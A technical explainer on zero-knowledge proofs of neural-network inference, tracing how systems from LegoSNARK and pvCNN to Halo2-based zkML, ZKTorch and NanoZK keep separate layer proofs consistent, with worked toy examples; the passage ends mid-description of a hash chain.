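A neural network has two kinds of operation, which suit different proof systems. Matrix products and convolutions consist of huge numbers of multiplications in a regular pattern, which sum-check handles well. ReLU and pooling need little computation per value but often involve comparing numbers, which is why SafetyNets left out ReLU and the zkCNN prover has to supply binary digits. Designers can save a lot of work by proving each kind of layer with the method that suits it, but the layers then have separate proofs, which makes the cheat with (7, 0) possible again. From 2019, designers could prevent this by having the prover commit to the activations and prove that the commitments match.

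### Why one proof system rarely suits every layer

General-purpose zkSNARKs of the period, such as Pinocchio and Groth16, encode a circuit as a quadratic arithmetic program (QAP). Every multiplication gets a label, and three polynomials L, R and O run through the left inputs, the right inputs and the outputs at those labels. The toy network's second layer has the multiplications 3·1 = 3 and 1·(−2) = −2. With the labels 0 and 1, the polynomials are

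L(x) = 3 − 2x, R(x) = 1 − 3x, O(x) = 3 − 5x

and so

L(x)·R(x) − O(x) = 6x² − 6x = 6·x·(x − 1)

This is a multiple of x(x − 1), so it is zero at both labels and both multiplications are correct. If the prover gave 9 as the first output, the difference at x = 0 would be −6, and dividing by x(x − 1) would leave a remainder. The verifier tests divisibility at a single secret point, which the setup has hidden in the public keys, so the proof can be tiny. In Pinocchio it has eight group elements, whatever the size of the computation.

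The computational burden falls on the prover. For N multiplications, it needs on the order of N cryptographic operations and N·log²N ordinary ones, according to Chabanne, Keuffer and Molva in *Embedded Proofs for Verifiable Neural Networks*. The product of two 200 × 200 matrices requires eight million multiplications, while ReLU on the 40,000 results needs only 800,000 constraints, at the 20 per value that Weng and colleagues count for pvCNN. Convolution also requires many multiplications, because a plain circuit multiplies every kernel weight once for every output value, as Fiore (2024) points out in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Secure and Private Machine Learning*.

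Chabanne and colleagues considered proving each part of the network separately, but rejected the simple version because the prover would have to send all the intermediate results and would give its weights away. They instead let one general-purpose proof check the specialised ones. For a network with two matrix products and a ReLU between them, the general-purpose proof shows that

Verify_1(π_1, x, t_1) = 1, t_2 = ReLU(t_1), Verify_2(π_2, t_2, y) = 1

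where π_1 and π_2 are sum-check proofs of the two products. The values t_1 and t_2 belong to a single circuit. The t_2 that comes out of ReLU is the same t_2 that goes into the check of π_2, so the cheater has no place to insert a second activation.

The drawback is that the circuit must contain a complete verifier for each specialised proof, which is worthwhile only if checking a product takes far less work than computing it. The specialised proofs must also be publicly verifiable, because whoever produces the outer proof also runs the inner verifiers, and could forge the inner proofs if verifying them required a secret.

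### Commit-and-prove, and a link between two keys

*LegoSNARK* (Campanelli, Fiore and Querol, 2019) instead keeps the specialised proofs separate, and the verifier checks each of them directly. The proofs can be linked because each one is about data inside a commitment. The public statement contains the commitment, and the proof shows that the prover knows an opening of it that satisfies a given relation.

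The proofs for two layers could refer to the same commitment, as in *NanoZK*, if they used the same commitment key, meaning the same public group elements G_1, G_2 and U. With mixed proof systems, they generally don't. In the version of Groth16 that Weng and colleagues use, the commitment is part of the proof and a circuit-specific setup generates its key, so each layer commits under its own key.

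In the toy network, the proof for layer 1 comes with a commitment to its output, and the proof for layer 2 comes with a commitment to its input:

C = 3·G_1 + 1·G_2 + r·U

C′ = 3·G′_1 + 1·G′_2 + r′·U′

These are two unrelated-looking group elements, and nobody can tell from them that the vectors agree. A third proof, the link proof, establishes this. For a vector h of any length, the link relation is

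C = Σ h_i·G_i + r·U and C′ = Σ h_i·G′_i + r′·U′

The statement consists of C, C′ and the two keys, and the witness is (h, r, r′). Because the same h must satisfy both equations, the proof shows that C and C′ commit to the same value.

In a textbook protocol simpler than the one in *LegoSNARK*, the prover demonstrates this without revealing h. The prover picks random masks, say 10 and 40, and commits to the vector (10, 40) under both keys. The verifier sends a random challenge, say 5. The prover answers with each mask plus five times the corresponding entry of h, which gives 10 + 15 = 25 and 40 + 5 = 45, and sends the blinding numbers combined in the same way. Adding two Pedersen commitments under the same key gives a commitment to the sum of their vectors, so the verifier can check that the commitment to the masks plus 5·C is a commitment to (25, 45), and that the same holds under the second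 key with C′.

If C′ contains (7, 0), the cheater could use the masks (−10, 45) under the second key, because −10 + 35 = 25 and 45 + 0 = 45. But these masks work only if the challenge is 5, and the cheater doesn't know the challenge when it commits to them.

This protocol also has the extractor that knowledge soundness requires. The extractor lets the prover answer the challenge 5, rewinds it to the point just after it sent the masks, and sends the challenge 6 instead. The answers are now 28 and 46, which exceed the first answers by 3 and 1, the entries of the vector h. Because the prover gives a single set of answers for both commitments, the extractor gets one vector that opens both.

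In this protocol the prover sends one number for each entry of h, which is too much for large activations. LegoSNARK has a succinct link proof called CPlink. It treats the two equations as one system of linear equations,

(C, C′) = M·(h_1, h_2, r, r′)

where the rows of M are (G_1, G_2, U, 0) and (G′_1, G′_2, 0, U′), and proves that the prover knows a solution. Ordinary soundness wouldn't be enough here, since some solution exists for any C and C′ at all.

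### Why the substitute activation fails

The verifier now has three proofs for the toy network, and an extractor can get an opening from each:

- from the proof for layer 1, an opening of C to some h with h = f_1(x; W_1);
- from the link proof, a single vector g that opens both C and C′;
- from the proof for layer 2, an opening of C′ to some h′ with y = f_2(h′; W_2).

If both commitments are binding, the prover can find only one opening for each. Then h = g because both open C, and g = h′ because both open C′. So both layers used the same vector, which is the joint statement the customer wanted.

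The cheater needs h′ to be a vector such as (7, 0), but the customer's input and the committed weights force h to be (3, 1). The linked vector g can't equal both, so the cheater would have to open either C or C′ to two different vectors, which the binding property rules out.

This argument depends on two conditions. First, the verifier's software must check that C and C′ in the link proof are the same commitments used in the proofs for layers 1 and 2, respectively. If it accepts fresh commitments, the link proof does not connect the two layer proofs. Second, the model holder must not control the setup. In Groth16-type systems, the setup produces a trapdoor along with the public keys, and by the definition of zero knowledge, anyone who holds the trapdoor can simulate a proof without a witness. A model holder who kept the trapdoor could therefore forge a link proof between (3, 1) and (7, 0).

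Linked commitments have some advantages over a chain of sum-checks. Once the model holder has run the network and knows all the activations, several machines can prove different layers at the same time and in any order. An activation that feeds two places, as in a residual connection, is linked to each. But the prover has to do cryptographic work for every entry of every activation. Fiore notes that in sum-check systems such as zkCNN, the cryptographic work grows only with the size of the input and the weights.

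### vCNN: convolution as one product of polynomials

*vCNN* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2020) reduced the prover's work for convolution from the order of l·n to the order of l + n, where l is the number of weights in the kernel and n is the number of values in the data. Weng and colleagues explain that vCNN rewrites a sum of products as a product of sums and puts polynomials, instead of numbers, on the wires of the circuit.

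As an example, slide the kernel (1, 2) along the data (3, 1, 4). The outputs are 1·3 + 2·1 = 5 and 1·1 + 2·4 = 9. Now write the kernel backwards as 2 + Z and the data as 3 + Z + 4Z². Their product is

(2 + Z)·(3 + Z + 4Z²) = 6 + 5Z + 9Z² + 4Z³

and the two outputs appear as the middle coefficients. The outer coefficients come from positions where the kernel hangs over the edge, and the network ignores them. To test the whole convolution, it is enough to compare the two sides at one random point. At Z = 10 they are 12·413 and 4,956, which are equal.

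Lee and colleagues report that vCNN made proving 20 times faster for a simple MNIST network and 18,000 times faster for VGG16. The second number mostly reflects how slow the older method was. The zkCNN team estimated that its 88-second proof for VGG16 was 1,264 times faster than vCNN, which implies that vCNN would take about 31 hours. If that is roughly right, the older method would have taken more than 60 years, so its proving time must have been extrapolated.

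### pvCNN: a network split between two parties

Weng and colleagues designed pvCNN for a marketplace where a developer advertises an image-recognition model and outside testers check its accuracy on their own private images. The testers encrypt the images with homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on data without decrypting them. This adds a computational overhead of nearly four to five orders of magnitude, so only part of the network runs this way. The developer keeps the first part, PriorNet, and runs it on the encrypted images. A server then receives PriorNet's decrypted output and runs the rest of the network, LaterNet, on unencrypted numbers.

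The split only partly protects privacy, because the server sees LaterNet's weights and an intermediate activation from which it might try to reconstruct the tester's image. A later split leaks less about the image but requires more encrypted computation. With LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, evaluating PriorNet on one encrypted image took 13 seconds when it ended at the first convolution and 54 seconds when it ended at the first fully connected layer. Storage rose from 5 megabytes to 1.7 gigabytes. These figures don't include any proofs. PriorNet also has to replace ReLU with a quadratic polynomial, because homomorphic encryption handles only additions and multiplications efficiently. LaterNet can keep ReLU.

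For the matrix products, Weng and colleagues use a quadratic matrix program (QMP), in which each wire carries a whole matrix. Multiplying W by X then takes a single gate, and the polynomial t(x) that must divide the difference has degree one instead of degree eight million. The check that W·X = Y has the form

tr(Zᵀ·W·X) − tr(Zᵀ·Y) = 0

where Z is a random matrix and tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Written out, the left side multiplies each entry of W·X − Y by the corresponding entry of Z and adds everything up.

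In the toy network, batching the queries (2, 1) and (3, 4) makes them the columns of X. With W = W_1, the true product W·X has rows (3, 7) and (1, −1). If the prover claims that the last entry is 0, the only nonzero entry of W·X − Y is the −1 at the bottom right, and the check gives −z_22. It passes only if the random number z_22 is zero.

pvCNN also has to turn convolutions into matrix products. It packs M kernels, shifted to all their positions and padded with zeros, into a square matrix with M·n² rows, where n is the image width. The other matrix holds up to M·n² images. ReLU and pooling layers in LaterNet still use ordinary QAP circuits, and Groth16-type proofs cover both kinds of layer.

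CPlink joins the separate proofs. Weng and colleagues write out one case in full, which joins two proofs about the first layer. Each encrypted value in that layer is a polynomial with thousands of coefficients. One proof shows that the prover evaluated all these polynomials correctly at a random point, and the other shows that the resulting numbers satisfy the matrix product. The link proof shows that the commitments to W, X and Y in the two proofs open to the same values. Weng and colleagues state that the same method links any two successive layers.

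At the boundary between PriorNet and LaterNet, the proof would also have to cover the decryption, because PriorNet's proof is about an encrypted activation and LaterNet's is about the decrypted one. A ciphertext and its plaintext are different vectors, so proving that two openings are equal wouldn't link them. Weng and colleagues don't write out a relation that covers the decryption. This matters because the developer and the server may collude.

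pvCNN also merges the proofs from different testers into one. A later customer doesn't have to check even that. A committee checks it and posts the majority verdict on the platform, so customers who rely on the verdict trust the committee instead of the mathematics.

### What the pvCNN measurements cover

The main result compares a QMP with a QAP on the product of two 200 × 200 matrices filled with random whole numbers from 0 to 10. The QMP made proving 13.9 times faster and setup 17.6 times faster, and it shrank the public keys from about 769 megabytes to 3.7 megabytes. The QAP system allows at most ten million multiplications, which limits it to matrices slightly larger than these, while the QMP handled matrices up to 3,360 × 3,360.

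So the comparison is between two ways of proving one matrix product. Weng and colleagues report no times for the link proofs, for merging the proofs of several testers, or for proving a complete network. The tests therefore don't measure how much overhead layer consistency adds in pvCNN, or how much of the 13.9-fold gain remains in a network with ReLU, pooling and links. They did time ReLU and pooling separately on a 3,360 × 3,360 matrix, where proving took about 24 minutes for ReLU and 50 seconds for pooling.

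The results for a real convolutional layer are worse. With 1,000 MNIST images, the reported proof size is 351 megabytes and the reported verification time is about 54,000 seconds (15 hours), although a desktop computer can multiply matrices of this size in seconds. The proof takes up roughly 32 bytes per matrix entry, so it is not succinct in practice. Some of these figures may be misprints, since the table lists exactly the same proof size for CIFAR-10, where the matrices have almost twice as many entries. If they are even roughly right, the QMP shifted much of the work from the prover to the verifier.

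### Mystique: consistency for one designated verifier

Mystique, which Chenkai Weng, Kang Yang and colleagues (a different group from the pvCNN team) presented in 2021, does without public commitments at each boundary. It relies on authenticated values. For every hidden number v, the prover holds v and a tag m, while the verifier holds a key k for that number and one secret Δ for the entire session. They satisfy

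m = k + Δ·v

A preliminary protocol hands these out so that the prover never learns k or Δ and the verifier never learns v.

In arithmetic modulo 101, with Δ = 8 and keys 20 and 50, the two entries of h_1 = (3, 1) have tags 20 + 8·3 = 44 and 50 + 8·1 = 58. To pass the first entry off as 7, the prover would need the tag 20 + 8·7 = 76, which is 44 + 4Δ. It would have to guess Δ, and a real system chooses Δ from a range far too large for guessing to be practical.

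The next layer works directly on the authenticated values. If the weights (1, −2) were public, the prover would compute the output's tag as 44 − 2·58 = −72, and the verifier would compute its key as 20 − 2·50 = −80. An output of 1 would pass the check because −80 + 8·1 = −72, while an output of 7 would fail because −80 + 8·7 = −24. If the weights are secret, they are authenticated too, and each multiplication needs an extra check. In both cases, the layers need no separate linking step because the verifier checks layer 2 with its keys from layer 1.

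ReLU requires the binary digits of a number, which are held in a different kind of authenticated value. Mystique's main contribution is a set of efficient conversions between such representations. For each conversion, the prover must show that both representations encode the same number, so the consistency problem recurs.

The guarantee holds only for the verifier who took part. Anyone who knows Δ can make up valid tags for any values, so a recording of the session proves nothing to a court or a later customer. The method therefore can't be used in pvCNN's marketplace, where the buyer arrives after the tests are over. The prover and verifier must also exchange a lot of data. In *Range-Arithmetic*, Rahimi and Khalaj (2025) put Mystique's communication at order n² for a product of n × n matrices with rounding, and attribute this to splitting numbers into bits.

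### Linked commitments in 2025

Rahimi and Khalaj's own system uses sum-check for the matrix products but commits to every layer's output. Because all the commitments use the same key, the next layer can take that commitment as its input, and no link proof is needed.

The shared key also makes rounding easier to check. Suppose the prover has committed to a product c and to c′, which is c rounded by dropping its last s binary digits. The verifier can compute a commitment to the discarded part, c − 2^s·c′, from the two commitments alone. The prover uses range proofs to show that this part is small and that c′ lies in its permitted range. For ReLU, the prover commits to y = |a| and shows that y² = a² and that y isn't negative. The verifier then uses the commitments to check that 2·ReLU(a) = a + y. If a = (7, −1), then y = (7, 1) and ReLU(a) = (7, 0).

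The system doesn't aim for zero knowledge. Its commitments have no blinding factors, so someone who guesses an activation can confirm the guess by recomputing its commitment. The largest complete test used a four-layer MNIST network with about 10,000 weights. Proving took 230 milliseconds and verification took 154. The test shows that the parts work together, but the verifier saves no time at this size, because a laptop can run such a network in well under a millisecond.

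In *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision*, Riasi, Wang and colleagues (2025) present ZIP, a system that uses commit-and-prove for networks that compute with standard 64-bit floating-point numbers. A floating-point number includes its own exponent, so two layers that hold the same bits hold the same value, whereas quantised layers also need the same scale. ZIP proves a non-linear function by bounding the relative error instead of recomputing it step by step. Riasi and colleagues report that this makes the circuits for activation functions up to three orders of magnitude smaller. They tested ZIP on digits, faces and film-review sentences. Rahimi and Khalaj object that ZIP's communication still grows with n².

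*Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) replaces the chain of layers with a graph. Each node is one atomic matrix operation, linear or non-linear. For the toy network, the root is the output y, the nodes below it are the product with W_2, the ReLU and the product with W_1, and the leaves are W_2, W_1 and x. The prover starts with a claim about the root and reduces it, node by node, to claims about the leaves. Every operation has the same interface, so the prover can carry a claim from a ReLU to a matrix product without a special connection for that pair. The method is similar to carrying a claim down the network with sum-check, but it covers operations with quite different proofs.

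A second proof then confirms that the prover carried out all the reductions correctly. The verifier sees only this proof, so it doesn't learn the graph, whereas pvCNN assumes that the architecture is public. A verifier that can't see the graph can't notice if the model holder removes a layer, so the commitment has to fix the graph as well as the weights. Cong and colleagues list the lack of a short commitment to the full network among the obstacles they had to overcome.

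For M operations on n × n matrices, Cong and colleagues' prover takes on the order of M·n² steps, and both proof size and verification time grow only with log(M·n). A schoolbook matrix product takes on the order of n³ steps, so for large matrices, running the network could take longer than proving it. Actual times for a real model also depend on constant factors, which these growth rates omit. The team published its code in December 2025 with a badge from the International Association for Cryptologic Research, which certifies that the software works, a lower standard than reproducing the results.

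## 2022 to 2025: the whole network in one circuit

A single proof that covers all the layers avoids the extra cryptographic work of linking separate proofs at every boundary. Kang and colleagues did this in 2022 with Halo2, a general-purpose proof system from the developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash. Most earlier teams had designed special protocols for convolutions or matrix products, but Kang and colleagues argued that an off-the-shelf system was enough if they carefully translated the network into the system's equations.

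### The network as a grid

Halo2 arranges a computation in a rectangular grid of field elements. A custom gate is a polynomial equation that the cells of a row must satisfy, and a column of zeros and ones, called a selector, switches the gate on or off for each row. The main gate in Kang and colleagues' circuit computes a dot product. With room for two inputs per row, the toy network's run on (2, 1) takes three rows:

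| Row | Inputs | Weights | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3, 1 | 1, −2 | 1 | (no ReLU) |

The gate checks each row separately. A cheater could write (7, 0) into the inputs of row 3 and change the sum to 7, and every row would still satisfy the gate. So putting all the layers in one circuit doesn't by itself make them consistent.

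Copy constraints link the rows by forcing pairs of cells to hold the same value, wherever they are in the grid. Here, the first input in row 3 must equal the ReLU output in row 1, and the second must equal the ReLU output in row 2. Under other copy constraints, the inputs in rows 1 and 2 must equal the customer's x, and the last sum must equal the announced y. The security proof in *TeleSparse* (Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson, 2025) relies partly on these constraints, because a model holder who changed a layer's input in a way that affected the output would have to break one.

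### Checking all the copies at once

A large circuit may need thousands of these equalities or more, and a separate equation for each would make it much bigger. According to *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025), a study of proof systems for blockchain programs, the permutation argument replaces those equations with a single polynomial check. The circuit's designer fixes a permutation, which *Artemis* (2024) defines as a one-to-one mapping from a set of cells onto itself. The permutation swaps cells that must be equal and leaves the rest in place. If the swapped values are equal, the grid stays the same.

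Take just two cells. Cell 1 holds the first ReLU output, a, and cell 2 holds the first input of the next layer, b. The verifier draws two random numbers, β and γ, and the prover must show that

(a + 1·β + γ)·(b + 2·β + γ) = (a + 2·β + γ)·(b + 1·β + γ)

On the left, each value appears with the number of its own cell. On the right, the cell numbers have traded places.

With β = 2 and γ = 1, the honest values 3 and 3 give 6·8 = 48 on the left and 8·6 = 48 on the right. The cheater's values, 3 and 7, give 6·12 = 72 on the left and 8·10 = 80 on the right, so the check fails.

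The two sides always differ by β·(b − a), which is 2·4 = 8 here, so unequal values pass only if β is zero. The probability of that is 1/p, or about one in 2^254 in the field that Kang and colleagues use. For a grid of n cells, each side is a product of n factors, and the probability that any mismatch passes is at most n/p, which is less than one in 10^67 even for a billion cells.

With more than two cells, a cheater who knew β and γ in advance could choose several wrong values whose errors cancel, so the prover has to commit to the columns before β and γ are chosen. The prover then adds a column with a running product, which starts at 1 and, for each cell, is multiplied by the left factor and divided by the right one. For the honest pair, the product goes from 1 to 6/8 and back to 1, while for the cheater it ends at 72/80, or 0.9. Another gate checks each step, and the verifier tests the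 resulting polynomial equation at one random point, which adds another tiny chance of accepting a false proof.

The same method handles a value that is used more than once. If a residual connection needs an activation in two later places, the permutation sends cell 1 to cell 2, cell 2 to cell 3 and cell 3 back to cell 1, so all three must hold the same value. The permutation is part of the circuit's public description, so the prover can't change it from one proof to the next. It covers every boundary between layers as long as the circuit's author has included every pair of cells that must match.

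### Lookup tables for ReLU and other functions

Earlier circuits needed many constraints to check ReLU. A Halo2 circuit can instead use a table of every valid input-output pair, and the prover uses a lookup argument to show that each pair in the grid is in the table. For integers from −8 to 7, ReLU's table has 16 rows, from (−8, 0) to (7, 7). The query (3, 4) gives 7 and −1 in the toy network's first layer, so the prover has to show that (7, 7) and (−1, 0) are in the table.

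There are several ways to prove this. The toolkit ezkl, which South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, use for their experiments, relies on a method called logUp. The verifier first draws a random number that merges each pair into a single number. If it draws 10, then (7, 7) becomes 7 + 10·7 = 77 and (−1, 0) becomes −1. The prover states how often it uses each table row and shows that

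1/(α − 77) + 1/(α + 1) = Σ_j m_j/(α − t_j)

at a random point α, where the t_j are the merged table rows and the m_j are the counts. In this example the count is 1 for two rows and 0 for the other 14. Suppose a cheater claims that ReLU turns −1 into 5. This pair merges into 49, so the left side contains 1/(α − 49). No table row merges into 49, so no choice of counts can reproduce that term, and the two sides agree at only a few values of α.

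Lookups also make it possible to prove a maximum, which SafetyNets had to replace with a sum. To prove that 4 is the largest entry of (3, 1, 2, 4), ezkl subtracts 3 (one less than the claimed maximum) from each entry and applies ReLU, which gives (0, 0, 0, 1). The circuit checks that every result is 0 or 1 and that at least one is 1. A claimed maximum of 3 would fail because it leaves a 2 in the list, and a claimed maximum of 5 would fail because it leaves only zeros.

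The lookup tables must cover every value that might enter the function, so a few extreme activations can make them very long. Each lookup argument also adds a column, two equality constraints and a gate, according to *ZK-IMG* (2022), which uses the same kind of circuit to prove how somebody edited a photograph. Kang and colleagues combine ReLU and rescaling in one table. Each layer has its own scale and would otherwise need its own table, so they give all the scales the same denominator and divide by it in a gate before the lookup, which lets the layers share a table.

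### Hashing the hidden weights inside the circuit

Kang and colleagues hash the model's weights inside the circuit to bind the model holder to them. They use Poseidon, a hash function built from additions and multiplications in a prime field, so the circuit can compute it without splitting numbers into bits.

Here too, the guarantee depends on equality between cells. The weights that enter the hash must equal the weights that enter the dot products, or the model holder could hash the genuine weights and compute with others. If the input is secret, the circuit hashes it too, and the same condition applies.

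Hashing adds a lot of work, about as much as the inference itself in Kang and colleagues' networks. Maheri and colleagues describe a method that takes less work, which puts the weights in a fixed column that is the same in every proof. The verification key, which the customer needs anyway, contains a commitment to that column and so identifies the model. South and colleagues attach what they call a weight hash to every proof, though it appears to be a polynomial commitment rather than a hash that the circuit computes.

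### The first proofs for ImageNet

Earlier tests mostly used tiny images of digits or everyday objects. Kang and colleagues generated proofs of inference for MobileNet v2, a compact image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in a thousand categories. Top-5 accuracy, the measure used here, is how often the right category is among the network's five best guesses.

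| Width setting, image size | Top-5 accuracy | Proving time | Verification time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 96 pixels | 59.1% | 163 s | 0.74 s | 6.5 KB |
| 0.5, 224 pixels | 75.7% | 1,531 s | 6.32 s | 7.6 KB |
| 0.75, 192 pixels | 79.2% | 2,458 s | 10.27 s | 6.0 KB |

The most accurate version took about 41 minutes to prove, after a one-time setup of 22 minutes. None of these runs includes the weight hash, so the proofs don't tie the output to a particular model. Including the hash would roughly double the proving time.

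Kang and colleagues claim their system is at least ten times faster than previous work, but they couldn't reproduce the older systems and estimated their times from published results. Their estimate for zkCNN, at least 1,597 seconds for the smallest MobileNet, looks doubtful. Liu and colleagues measured 88 seconds for zkCNN on their version of VGG16, which by the usual counts needs far more multiplications.

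At these speeds nobody would prove every prediction, so Kang and colleagues propose spot checks. The provider answers without proofs, and the customer gives hashes of the inputs and answers to an escrow service. The customer can then demand proofs for a random sample, and a provider that fails to produce them loses its deposit. A sample of 366 predictions can show, with 95% confidence, that no more than 1% are false. The sample costs about $61 for the smallest MobileNet, however many predictions the provider made. Google's image-recognition service charges $1,500 for a million images, so the sample would add about 4% to that price. It would almost certainly miss a single false answer in a million, but the customer can also contest any suspicious answer before the round ends.

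### ezkl and verifiable evaluation

South and colleagues use single circuits to prove a different claim, that a private model achieved its published benchmark results. They worry about vendors who tune a model for safety, report the results and then serve a version without the tuning because it performs better. They compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

The ezkl toolkit reads a network in ONNX, a standard file format, and turns each operation into constraints for the Halo2 proof system. The provider runs the model on a benchmark, proves each answer, and publishes the proofs with a hash of the model's weights. Anyone can then compute the score from the proven answers. To keep individual answers private, the provider can use another circuit that checks all the proofs and reveals only the final score, but this takes more computation. If a customer later challenges an answer, the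 provider must prove that a model with the same weight hash produces it.

The proof can therefore come after the answer, an approach South and colleagues call "predict, then prove". They admit that this slightly weakens the guarantee, because a late proof shows that the committed model gives this answer, not that the provider ran it at the time. This hardly matters to the customer who made the challenge, since the answer is the committed model's either way. A more serious limitation is that a provider can train a model to do well on the benchmark and then serve that same model with valid proofs.

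The tests covered eight kinds of model, from linear regression to a very small language model. Proving time grew more with the number of operations than with the number of weights. An image decoder with about 1.1 million weights took 142 seconds to prove, while nanoGPT, with only 250,000 weights, took 2,781 seconds because its circuit had more than four times as many constraints. The nanoGPT proof covered one step of text generation and took 2.69 seconds to check. Each further token needs another proof.

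To build proofs for a given circuit, the prover needs a file called the proving key. This file was 14 megabytes for a small digit classifier, 16 gigabytes for the image decoder and 219 gigabytes for nanoGPT. South and colleagues name the key's size as the main limit on model size.

### Why memory runs out

Each column of the grid becomes a polynomial whose degree grows with the number of rows. The prover has to commit to the columns before it learns β and γ, and then needs their contents again for the running product and the final checks. Because the copy constraints connect cells across the whole grid, the prover can't discard one layer's data before starting the next unless it recomputes that data later.

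The number of rows must also be a power of two. The nanoGPT circuit has about 9.4 million constraints, just above 2^23 (8.4 million), so by South and colleagues' formula it takes as much work as one with 2^24 (16.8 million). A slightly smaller model that fit within 2^23 rows would have taken about half as much.

Maheri and colleagues try to shrink the circuit by changing the network. They first set the least important half of the weights to zero. A zero weight adds nothing to a dot product, so the circuit can leave out its row. This leaks a little information, because the verifier can estimate the share of zero weights from the size of the verification key.

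The method next narrows the range of values that enter the activation functions, which allows shorter lookup tables. For ReLU this works because multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. In the toy network, the query (3, 4) sends 7 into the first ReLU. If the model holder halves the first row of W_1 and doubles the first entry of W_2, ReLU receives 3.5, and the output is still 3.5·2 = 7. GELU, a smoother function that many transformers use, scales this way only approximately, so the method also has to limit how much the network's output changes.

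On ResNet-20, a small image network, the two changes together reduced memory from 120.2 to 39.8 gigabytes (67%) and proving time from 564 to 307 seconds (46%). Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, fell from 67.9% for the unpruned network in the same circuit to 67.2%, a relative loss of about 1%. The original floating-point network reached 68.7%. Narrowing the range alone saved 39% of the memory on ResNet-20 but almost nothing on MobileNet, where the number of constraints was probably the bottleneck.

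Savings of this size aren't enough for transformers. Tiny-ViT, an image transformer with about five million weights, would need more than 10 terabytes of memory in a single circuit. Maheri and colleagues split it into 24 circuits, which still took an average of 357 gigabytes and 869 seconds each, or nearly six hours in total if one machine proves them in turn. Splitting the network also brings back the boundaries between proofs. Copy constraints can't connect separate circuits, so the verifier has to check that the commitment to each part's output equals the commitment to the next part's input.

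### ZKTorch: small blocks and folded proofs

*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) gives up the single circuit but keeps its generality. Its compiler translates an ONNX file into a graph of basic blocks, such as addition, matrix multiplication or a table lookup, each with its own short protocol. Twenty types of block are enough for 61 kinds of layer, including those of image networks, recurrent networks and transformers. The compiler also simplifies the graph. For example, an ONNX file may express GELU as eight arithmetic operations, which the compiler replaces with one lookup.

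The prover commits to every input, output and intermediate activation with KZG, a type of polynomial commitment. When one block feeds another, the commitment to the first block's output is also the commitment to the second block's input. All blocks use the same public parameters, so, as in Rahimi and Khalaj's system, they need no link proofs. To substitute (7, 0), a cheater would have to break the commitment's binding property. A residual connection uses one commitment in two places.

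This lets the verifier check some operations with very little computation. KZG commitments add up in the same way as Pedersen commitments, so the verifier can check an addition by adding commitments. Rearranging data is harder to check because the order of the numbers affects the commitment. ZKTorch has special blocks for this, the most flexible of which is based on the permutation argument from Plonk. ZKTorch therefore still uses copy constraints, but they apply within a block and no longer span the entire network.

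A large model produces a huge number of these small proofs. ZKTorch therefore uses an accumulation scheme, which folds two claims into one and leaves a single claim per type of block to check at the end. Suppose the claims are 2·3 = 6 and 4·5 = 20, and the verifier draws the random number 10. The prover adds ten times each number in the second claim to the corresponding number in the first:

2 + 40 = 42, 3 + 50 = 53, 6 + 200 = 206

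The product 42·53 is 2,226 rather than 206 because multiplying the sums also creates cross terms. The folded claim therefore has the relaxed form a·b = μ·c + e, where μ = 1 + 10 = 11 and the error term e is −40. These values satisfy the equation, since 11·206 − 40 = 2,226.

The prover can't choose e freely because it must commit to the cross term, here −4, before it learns the random number, and e is the cross term multiplied by that number, which is 10 in this example. If the second claim were the false 4·5 = 21, a cheating prover would have to commit to −15 to pass if the random number were 10, but to −16 if it were 11. The prover folds the commitments in the same way, and the verifier checks that the prover started from the commitments that connect the blocks.

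ZKTorch builds on Mira, a scheme that folds new proofs into a running total one after another. Chen and colleagues treat a new proof as a folded claim with μ = 1 and e = 0, so any two claims can be combined. Combining eight proofs then takes three parallel rounds instead of seven sequential steps. The method works for 13 of the 20 block types. The Plonk-based block is an exception because its running product would create too many cross terms. The compiler tries to avoid using this block.

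Chen and colleagues argue that the probability of the verifier accepting any false block is at most the sum of the blocks' individual error probabilities. This sum is negligible for up to 100,000 blocks and a 254-bit field. As with Groth16, the guarantee also requires that nobody keep the trapdoor from the KZG setup. Large groups usually run this setup together, and it is safe as long as at least one participant deletes their share.

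ZKTorch produced a proof for GPT-2 in 599 seconds, while ZKML, an earlier Halo2-based system, took 3,601 seconds on the same hardware. Proving Llama-2-7B, a much larger language model with seven billion weights, took 44 minutes with a prompt of only one token, and the proof was 22.85 megabytes. ResNet-50 has only 25.6 million weights but took 1 hour and 45 minutes, because an image network uses each weight many times. The slowest model to prove was 3D-UNet, which processes three-dimensional medical scans, at six and a half days.

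The server had 4 terabytes of memory, so these results don't show that the method would run on ordinary machines. Verification was also slow, taking 100 seconds for Llama-2-7B and four hours for 3D-UNet. A server with the weights could run Llama-2-7B on one token much faster than that, so at this prompt length the proof assures the customer about a model whose weights stay secret, but saves no computing time.

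## 2025 and 2026: one proof per transformer layer, joined by hashes or recursion

Large transformers don't fit into a single circuit on ordinary hardware, so designers went back to proving one layer at a time. Transformers suit this well. They are stacks of blocks with the same structure, each with attention, which mixes information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The residual connections begin and end inside a block, so only one activation enters it and one leaves.

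A machine that proves an L-block model one block at a time needs roughly 1/L of the memory it would need to prove the whole model at once, and several machines can prove different blocks in parallel. But the proofs must again be linked at every boundary, to show that each block's input is the previous block's output. NanoZK, which Wang published in March 2026 and later revised, links neighbouring proofs through shared commitments and a chain of hashes. ZK-DeepSeek, from November 2025, uses recursion to merge the proofs into one.

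### How NanoZK joins its proofs

The model holder first publishes c_W, the Merkle root of the weights. Wang defines it over the weights of the L blocks, but in the prover's algorithm, the prover also opens the weights of the embedding step, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output head, which turns the last activation into scores for the next token, against c_W. The tree therefore has to include both sets of weights. A provider that could choose its own output head could get almost any scores from a correctly computed last activation.

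For each query, the model holder runs the network and commits to every activation, from h_0 after the embedding to the output y, which counts as h_(L+1):

B_l = Σ_i h_(l,i)·G_i + r_l·U

This is the kind of commitment that hid (3, 1) in the toy network, with a fresh random number r_l for each layer. It takes up 33 bytes however large the activation is. Every layer uses the same G_i and U, so there is no need for link proofs. The model holder then computes a chain of digests with the hash function SHA-256:

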